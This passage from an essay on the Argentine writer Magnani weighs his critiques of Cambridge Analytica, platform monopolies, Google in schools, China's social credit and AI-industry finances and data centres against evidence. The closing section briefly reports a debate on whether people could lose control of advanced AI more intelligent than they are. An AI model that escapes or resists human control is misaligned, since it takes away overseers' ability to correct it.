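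Magnani tells Ayala that Cambridge Analytica looked for the most easily influenced voters in the states Trump could win, so that the campaign spent nothing on the rest. It worked out their personalities from their music, photographs and contacts, without testing each of them, and tailored its messages accordingly. It also tried to keep Clinton's supporters from voting. Facebook posts visible only to selected users repeatedly reminded people in black neighbourhoods of things Clinton had said about black Americans, and turnout there fell. Magnani also credits Trump's campaign chiefs, led by Steve Bannon, with understanding that white workers were tired of both parties. He says Cambridge Analytica detected and amplified this discontent, which mattered because Trump won so narrowly.

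The UK Information Commissioner, who had investigated the firm's servers and internal messages, reported to Parliament in October 2020, several months before the interview appeared. She found that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. Its claim to hold 5,000 pieces of information on each of 230 million Americans looked exaggerated. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for people who were not in the data it had used to build its models, and some of its staff doubted them. Executives had also admitted to the New York Times in 2017 that they never used personality profiles in the Trump campaign, which contradicts the most striking part of Magnani's account.

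The Commissioner, who enforces data law, did not measure the effect on votes, but political scientists have tried to measure the effects of campaigns. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, letters and phone calls, and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Hunt Allcott and colleagues later removed political advertisements from the feeds of tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks before the 2020 election. They detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

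Targeting can still help. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that tailoring messages to recipients could be about 70 percent more persuasive than simpler strategies, though mainly on one of the two policy issues they tested. Matching messages to more than one characteristic added nothing. This undercuts the idea of a detailed X-ray of each voter, since a campaign might do as well knowing only a person's party.

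The attempt to discourage black voters is better documented. Before the election, a Trump campaign official boasted to Bloomberg of "voter suppression operations", and in 2020 Channel 4 News, which Magnani cites, obtained a campaign database that listed 3.5 million black Americans under "Deterrence". It is less clear whether the attempt worked. Black turnout fell from about 67 percent in 2012 to 60 percent in 2016, but Barack Obama's absence from the ballot could explain most of the fall, since turnout had also been about 60 percent in 2004, before he first ran. Magnani did not need to claim that the targeting succeeded, because it is objectionable either way.

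### Why the companies look for new markets

Magnani's 2020 essay for Linares and colleagues, "Internet: del sueño democratizador al paraíso neoliberal" (Internet: from the democratising dream to the neoliberal paradise), explains why platforms spread from one business to another. People choose the platform their friends use, or the one with more drivers or rooms, so each market tends towards a single company. It can therefore make sense for a company to lose money for years to be the last one left.

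Uber was founded in 2009 and had lost about 8 billion dollars by 2017. Drawing on the researcher Luke Munn, Magnani described how Uber charged low commissions until it was strong in a city, ordered and cancelled thousands of rides from its rival Lyft, and used software called Greyball to stop government inspectors from getting rides. Uber also called its drivers entrepreneurs, which saved it the cost of employing them. Magnani asked how many billions in losses make a failure. Uber reported its first annual operating profit for 2023, so the strategy paid off for investors who could wait, much as Magnani had said they hoped it would.

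Google and Facebook had a different advantage, since their users write, film and photograph the material that attracts an audience. Magnani compares this to owning a bakery and getting the flour free. Newspapers have to pay for their material and could not match the platforms' advertising prices. But Magnani, following Srnicek, thought this market was close to its limits, because spending on advertising depends on the wider economy and each technical improvement made people's attention cheaper.

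That forecast was wrong, or at least far too early. Alphabet's advertising revenue roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024, from about 135 billion dollars to 265 billion. Magnani also considered new competitors unlikely, just as TikTok was becoming one. But his essay made an exception for companies that already had data and money, which he expected to enter other markets, and TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, had both.

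### Free tools for schools

Magnani expected technology companies to enter education, among other markets. Schools were short of money, governments wanted to look modern, and Google and Microsoft could offer a finished system at little or no charge. The pandemic then forced teachers to choose a system within days, and most chose one they already knew.

Magnani wrote the article *Virtual education* (2021) for Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions. In it, he says a company could use years of classroom data to work out what to sell to pupils and when, which of them to recruit early, which have learning difficulties that make them less employable, and which are a credit risk because they behave erratically. Magnani told Ayala that such data would also help decide what people pay to rent a home.

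Magnani gives no example of a company using classroom data for loans or rents, and he does not discuss Google's statement that it does not use data from its main school services to target advertising. However, in 2024 Denmark's data protection authority found that 53 municipalities had no legal basis for letting Google use pupils' data to develop and improve its own products. This use is more ordinary than deciding on loans or rents, but it is close to Magnani's point that free services take something from users in return.

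Magnani asked schools to look at how each tool works behind the screen, rather than refuse technology. Zoom and Jitsi both let a class meet by video, but Zoom runs on its owner's servers, while Jitsi is free software that an institution can run on its own servers, as the Universidad Nacional de Quilmes and the state company ARSAT did. Magnani also thinks Moodle, a free teaching platform, has far more educational potential than Google Classroom. When schools closed, the university in Hurlingham, a district of Greater Buenos Aires, set up a Moodle for the local secondary schools and later offered it to the primary schools.

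The choice affects jobs and skills as well as privacy. Local staff maintain the servers, teachers can ask programmers for changes, and what they learn stays in the country. Magnani admits this may cost more at first than a finished product. Argentina's national universities could do it because they had twenty-five years of experience and a community of more than ten thousand specialists. A primary school has neither, so the case for Moodle there depends on a university or ministry doing the work, as in Hurlingham.

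Magnani also welcomed the decision to supply new state laptops for secondary schools only with Huayra, a Linux system that Argentina designed for its students. Earlier laptops had come with Windows, and he hoped pupils would stop thinking of it as the only system. But as with Android, open code does not stop Google from collecting data when a pupil opens Gmail, so the services a school tells its pupils to use matter more for privacy than the laptop does.

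Parents in Catalonia showed that people could act without waiting for the state. When schools asked them to authorise Google Classroom, some consulted Xnet, a digital rights group, instead of signing. Magnani contrasts this with Uruguay, where a similar debate over Google's Chromebook laptops ended differently.

### What the state should do

Magnani also takes precautions, and advises people to keep social networks off their phones and silence their messages. Acquaintances know that Magnani responds quickly only to phone calls. But these individual habits, like switching to DuckDuckGo, only reduce the harm.

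Magnani proposes that the state treat platforms as it treats food and medicine. The state requires labels on food but issues no warning about the phones everyone carries, which Magnani compares to an open bag of sweets. The comparison with food labels is the weaker half of the argument, since labels leave the decision to the individual and Magnani says individual decisions are not enough. Medicine is a better model because a regulator can keep a drug off the market. Some governments have since moved in that direction. In December 2025, Australia began requiring the largest social networks to keep out anyone under sixteen.

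India had banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in 2020, and Magnani asked why other countries should not do the same to Instagram, WhatsApp and Google's tools. The United States was considering a ban on TikTok because of the data it collected, so it could hardly call similar bans on American apps absurd. The point about double standards is fair, but a ban would also cut off people who rely on WhatsApp for work, and Magnani does not say what they would use instead.

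Magnani's example of a state that misuses such control is China, as in *Tensión en la red*. Magnani told Ayala that China was using a social ranking, constantly updated by apps, websites and GPS, in which people's points determine what they may consume. Magnani thought the West was heading the same way by subtler means.

Researchers describe a much less unified social credit system than Magnani does, and he seems to have merged several separate schemes into one. The government's 2014 plan covered companies as well as individuals, and Vincent Brussee of the Mercator Institute for China Studies found in 2022 that businesses were the system's main target and that no national score for citizens existed. The harshest penalties come from blacklists. For example, a court can blacklist people who refuse to pay a judgment, which stops them from buying air or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities, such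 as Rongcheng, did give residents points, but based them largely on official records and reports. Sesame Credit most resembles the score Magnani describes, but it is a voluntary commercial scheme from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, and it rewards customers with benefits such as rentals without a deposit.

Xinjiang would have been a better example. Human Rights Watch examined a police app there in 2019 and found that it used data about people's movements, phones and electricity use to pick out individuals for investigation. It identified suspects rather than ranking consumers, and those suspects could end up in detention.

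The Chinese case raises a problem for Magnani's proposals, because public servers would let the state access pupils' data. Magnani concedes in the education essay that public offices in Argentina do not always protect the sensitive data they hold, but proposes no limits on how the state could use the schools' data.

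## Current journalism and the critique of the AI industry

In September and October 2026, Cash, the Sunday economics supplement of Página/12, published three columns by Magnani on the finances of the AI industry. Herder also lists him as a contributor to Acción (a magazine of the Argentine cooperative movement), El Dipló (the Argentine edition of Le Monde diplomatique), the magazines Anfibia and Nueva Sociedad, and the news site Cenital, though some of these collaborations may have ended. It credits him with two novels and several short stories as well.

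Magnani's current subject matter suits the economics pages. In November 2026 he told Nataniel Peirano of DEF, an Argentine magazine on strategic affairs, that following the technology news means talking more about economics than about what the technology can do. The interview, which Infobae published as *La inteligencia artificial es una ruleta rusa* (2026), or "Artificial intelligence is Russian roulette", contains his fullest case against the industry.

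### *La mano invisible detrás del algoritmo*

Peirano introduced Magnani as the author of *La mano invisible detrás del algoritmo* (The invisible hand behind the algorithm). The publisher and date are unclear. The last book Herder's note mentions is *La jaula del confort*, which suggests that the new book came out after Herder wrote it. The title plays on Adam Smith's phrase for how a market coordinates people who each pursue their own gain.

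Describing the book to Peirano, Magnani said that technology has always depended on a cultural, economic and political setting, which determines what people develop and how it works in society. In Silicon Valley, he said, that setting is finance. Google and Meta made so much money that everyone else tries to repeat their formula with enormous funding, and finds that even a product with no future can make people rich in the meantime. Magnani calls this a *lógica tecnofinanciera*, or techno-financial logic, in which speculation drives the industry more than useful products do. In the book, he asks what remains when the smoke clears, and answers that there are some useful tools, along with bubbles, frauds and promises that nobody will ever keep.

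This goes further than Magnani's 2020 account of Uber, in which investors accepted years of losses because they hoped to own the only company left in the market. Under techno-financial logic, founders and early backers can profit even if the company never wins, as long as they sell before everyone else loses confidence.

### A bankruptcy that made some people rich

Peirano asked about a recent article on the bankruptcy of an AI company. This was almost certainly *Quedaron al desnudo los números inviables de una empresa de IAG* (2026), Magnani's 25 October column on Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to chatbots. The column's summary describes a company that never came close to a profitable model and faced lawsuits over its users' mental health and over intellectual property.

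Character.AI's history fits Magnani's theory well. Two former Google engineers founded it in 2021, and investors valued it at a billion dollars in 2023. In August 2024 Google hired the founders back and paid a reported 2.7 billion dollars to license the technology and buy out the investors. The deal was very profitable for those who left. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to La Nación's *Character.ai se declaró en convocatoria de acreedores* (2026), Disney offered 20 million dollars for its main assets, less than a hundredth of what Google had reportedly paid.

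The case is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. La Nación attributes the filing to both legal and technical costs, and some of the lawsuits were over the deaths of children. Character.AI's founders had also left. OpenAI faces similar lawsuits, but it has far more money and many more kinds of customers.

### Data centres and railways

Magnani thinks the AI business is unsustainable mainly because of the cost of data centres, the buildings full of chips on which AI runs. He told Peirano that investment in them, as a share of GDP, exceeds what was invested in the railways, which produced a bubble even though they were clearly useful.

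Magnani gave no figures, and the comparison looks wrong. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest more than 650 billion dollars that year, or about 2 percent of US GDP, most of it in data centres. British railway investment reached roughly 7 percent of national income in 1847, and the usual estimates of American railway investment at its peak are also well above 2 percent. Counting smaller builders such as Oracle would narrow the gap but not close it.

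The railway comparison does support Magnani's argument in another way, because track lasts for decades. A line whose first investors were ruined in the 1840s could still carry trains in 1900, whereas AI chips may be obsolete in five or six years. If everything the four companies bought in 2026 lasted five years, it would have to earn 130 billion dollars a year to cover its purchase price, before electricity, wages or interest. The buildings last longer than the chips, which lowers that figure somewhat, but the companies will also buy more equipment next year.

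Sales of AI were still far below that level at the start of 2026. OpenAI's revenue had reached an annual rate of about 20 billion dollars by the end of 2025. Anthropic, its closest rival, reported a rate of 14 billion in February, up from about 1 billion at the beginning of 2025. A business growing that fast may be able to pay for a great deal of equipment, but its growth may also slow too soon. The summary of Magnani's column of 11 October, *Consecuencias del modelo económico de la inteligencia artificial general* (2026), calls the investment unrecoverable, but nobody can know that yet.

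Chatbot revenue is also only part of the return on AI. Google and Meta use AI to choose advertisements and posts, and they report the resulting income as advertising. Sur's *IA*, an essay on the same bubble, found hardly any profit in AI and expected the big technology companies' earnings growth to weaken in 2025 and 2026. Alphabet's profit instead rose by about a third in 2025, to 132 billion dollars. Most of that money still comes from older businesses, so the increase doesn't prove that the data centres are a good investment, but it does mean Alphabet can bear the losses from a bad one for longer than Character.AI could.

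### A product can work and still lose money

Magnani told Peirano that AI would have to cost much less and work "infinitely better" to recover the investment in it. This underrates how well AI already works. By late 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were often finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

However, a tool can do many tasks well without being able to do a whole job. A company might buy one to speed up its staff and still need them.

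Even so, the investors may not get their money back. Chinese companies give away models that are only some months behind the best American ones, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them, which limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. In January 2025, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped reduce the value of the chipmaker Nvidia by almost 600 billion dollars in a day. As free models get better and cheaper to run, AI becomes more useful, but the companies that spent the most may find it harder to make a profit. Magnani could therefore be right about the investment even if he is wrong about what AI can do.

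### Workers as customers

Magnani sees only one source of profit large enough to repay the investment. Employers would have to replace workers on a huge scale and pay for AI subscriptions instead of wages. Magnani told Peirano that this would cause a social and economic collapse and leave the same companies with nobody to sell to.

The first step is doubtful. Americans earn about 13 trillion dollars a year in wages and salaries, so 650 billion is 5 percent of one country's wage bill, and the AI companies sell worldwide. If AI made office staff a tenth more productive, their employers could pay for it without dismissing anyone. Advertising is another possible source of the money, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in 2026. It is odd that advertising is missing from the argument, since it is central to Magnani's own history of Google and Peirano had just asked about it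 in relation to ChatGPT.

There is little sign of mass replacement so far. Peirano, introducing the interview, counted unkept promises of revolutions at work among the industry's troubles.

The delay is also awkward for the industry, because customers have little reason to pay much higher prices if they are neither cutting their wage bills nor earning more.

Magnani's second step, from replaced workers to lost customers, describes a real coordination problem. A company that replaces its staff saves all of their wages but loses very few sales, because those workers spent most of their pay elsewhere. If every company does the same, they all lose sales. But the money saved on wages still goes to shareholders as profit or to buyers as lower prices, and governments can tax some of it and pay it out again. Companies also sell to each other. The more likely danger is that the economy still has customers,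 but far fewer people have much to spend.

Magnani made a better argument in his 11 October column, one that doesn't depend on a collapse in demand. According to the column's summary, if the bet on AI "goes well" it will bring a brutal concentration of income, which gives people a reason to worry even if the technology succeeds. A Spanish economics article, *IA, macroeconomía y mercados* (2026), similarly predicts that AI will raise productivity but may strengthen dominant companies and widen inequality. Governments could respond through taxes and ownership rules, which affect who gets the income.

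### What a crash would destroy and what it would leave

To support the forecast of trouble, Magnani told Peirano that Deutsche Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Bank of England all warn of "at least" a correction, a marked fall in share prices. Their best-known warnings, from the autumn of 2025, were more cautious. The Bank of England said that the risk of a sharp correction had risen. George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank wrote that the boom could keep supporting US growth only if spending continued to accelerate, which he thought very unlikely. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a dot-com-style bust was possible, but less likely to spread through the financial system because companies had not paid for the boom mainly with debt. These warnings concerned markets or growth, and none supports the claim Magnani had made just before citing them, that AI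 companies will run out of customers.

The economist Luis Jorge Garay Salamanca warned in *Una nota analítica sobre la burbuja de la IA* (2025), published in a series of Colombia's national planning department, of grave consequences for the US and world economies if the bubble around the seven largest American technology companies burst. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the IMF, estimated in October 2025 that a stock market fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households about 20 trillion dollars and cut US growth by roughly two percentage points.

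Magnani's September column, *IA Generativa* (2026), also used the image of Russian roulette and concentrated on how such losses would spread. Its summary describes an all-or-nothing bet by companies and the US state, with ever closer financial ties to the rest of the economy. That is a fair reply to Gourinchas, because the companies have begun to borrow heavily. Meta alone sold 30 billion dollars of bonds in October 2025. Shareholders bear most of the loss when a company builds with its own profits, but when it borrows, the loss can also reach pension funds, insurers and banks. Russian roulette is still a misleading image, because it suggests a single fatal moment and known odds, and nobody knows the odds here.

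A fall in share prices is also poor evidence that AI has failed. Federico Kucher reported in *Dudas sobre la inversión en centros de datos* (2026) that shares in companies that build data centres slumped after the US midterm elections in November 2026. Investors feared that the new Congress would slow construction by limiting permission to build, a concern that has little to do with how well the technology works.

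The best reply to Magnani is that a crash can ruin investors and still leave something valuable behind. Sur makes this point, agreeing that there is a bubble but arguing that a new technology may still transform the economy later. Magnani himself has explained that the dot-com crash left cables and servers that the surviving companies used. He largely accepts the reply. He told Peirano that useful tools will remain and that the railways were useful despite their bubble.

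This time, many of the chips would be out of date within a few years, but the buildings, their connections to the power grid and the trained models would last. Published models can be copied at almost no cost, so Argentine universities could run one on their own servers, as Magnani urged them to do with Moodle and Jitsi. The reply is less comforting to anyone who loses a job or a pension in the crash, since other people may be the ones who benefit ten years later.

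### Data centres in Argentina

Magnani's interview with DEF also covered the environmental impact of data centres and the effects of AI in Argentina, both of which had become political questions by then. Mariano Roca, in *IA en Estados Unidos* (2026), reported a Harvard study that found that the largest American data centres use as much energy in a year as Indiana or Michigan. The International Energy Agency projected in April 2025 that data centres worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, around 3 percent of the world's total, up from about 415 in 2024, with AI as the main cause of the growth. The strain is mostly local, because data centres cluster where they can get land and a grid connection.

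In *La sombra de los data centers para IA* (2026), Laura Rocha writes that American voters rejected data centres because of electricity bills, water use and environmental damage, and that this affected the midterms. More than a hundred American communities had turned data centres away, according to *Argentinos* (2026), an opinion piece in Perfil that calls Argentines the caretakers of other people's AI.

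Since 2024 the Argentine government's incentive scheme for large investments, known as the RIGI, has offered tax, customs and currency advantages guaranteed for thirty years. María Josefina Lanzi described in *El potencial de los data centers* (2026) how the government hoped to attract data centres worth billions with a more ambitious version, the Súper RIGI. Leila Miller reported in *La industria tecnológica mundial explora la Patagonia* (2026) that Patagonia's cold climate, available energy and empty land were already drawing projects.

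The best-known plan dates from October 2025, when OpenAI and the company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre of up to 500 megawatts, costing up to 25 billion dollars. Running at full power all year, it would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, or roughly 3 percent of Argentina's present electricity consumption. Perfil asks how much of the money would stay in the country. It would probably be much less than 25 billion dollars, since most of the cost of such a centre is imported chips, and few people work there once it is finished.

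OpenAI (2025) argued the opposite in a report on Argentine productivity, saying that the country has the talent, start-ups and application businesses to turn AI into opportunities for workers and companies of every size, provided it coordinates its efforts. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it could be right about applications. But Argentine firms can build applications on servers anywhere, so the argument does little to justify tax breaks for a data centre in Patagonia.

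The plan also tests the idea of technological sovereignty that Magnani set out in *Tensión en la red*. In 2014 he regretted how little was invested in hosting data in Argentina. A foreign data centre would bring that investment, but its owner would decide what runs there, and a 2018 US law can require American companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Argentina would provide the land and power without owning or governing the system. The state could bargain for more, for instance by tying the tax advantages to reserved computing time for universities or to new power plants that also supply local towns.

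### Regulation and the loss of control

Magnani's earlier proposal to regulate platforms as the state regulates medicine would suit AI services in some respects. A regulator could require tests before a chatbot reaches children, which might have helped some of Character.AI's users. The proposal would not address a financial bubble, which calls for limits on borrowing and better disclosure of debts. It is unclear whether Magnani has extended the proposal to generative AI, or what rules he would want for data centres.

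It is also unclear whether Magnani thinks people could lose control of advanced AI, a question other Argentines were debating in the same weeks. The technology writer Santiago Bilinkis told Milagros Hadad, in *Si creamos una especie o criatura más inteligente que nosotros* (2026), that it is ridiculous to think people will set the rules for something more intelligent than they are. But Alexander Ditzend, president of the Argentine Society of Artificial Intelligence, said in Victoria Menghini's *No hay evidencia* (2026) that there is no evidence that AI is a danger to humanity.

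Bilinkis's conclusion does not follow from intelligence alone, since people design these systems and can choose what access to give them. Ditzend's position also has a gap, because a lack of evidence about today's systems is a weak guide to more capable future ones.

The economic argument cannot settle this question. A crash would slow the building of larger models, but the existing ones would still work, and a bankrupt company's creditors might sell them to the highest bidder. Companies short of money could also be tempted to spend less on safety.
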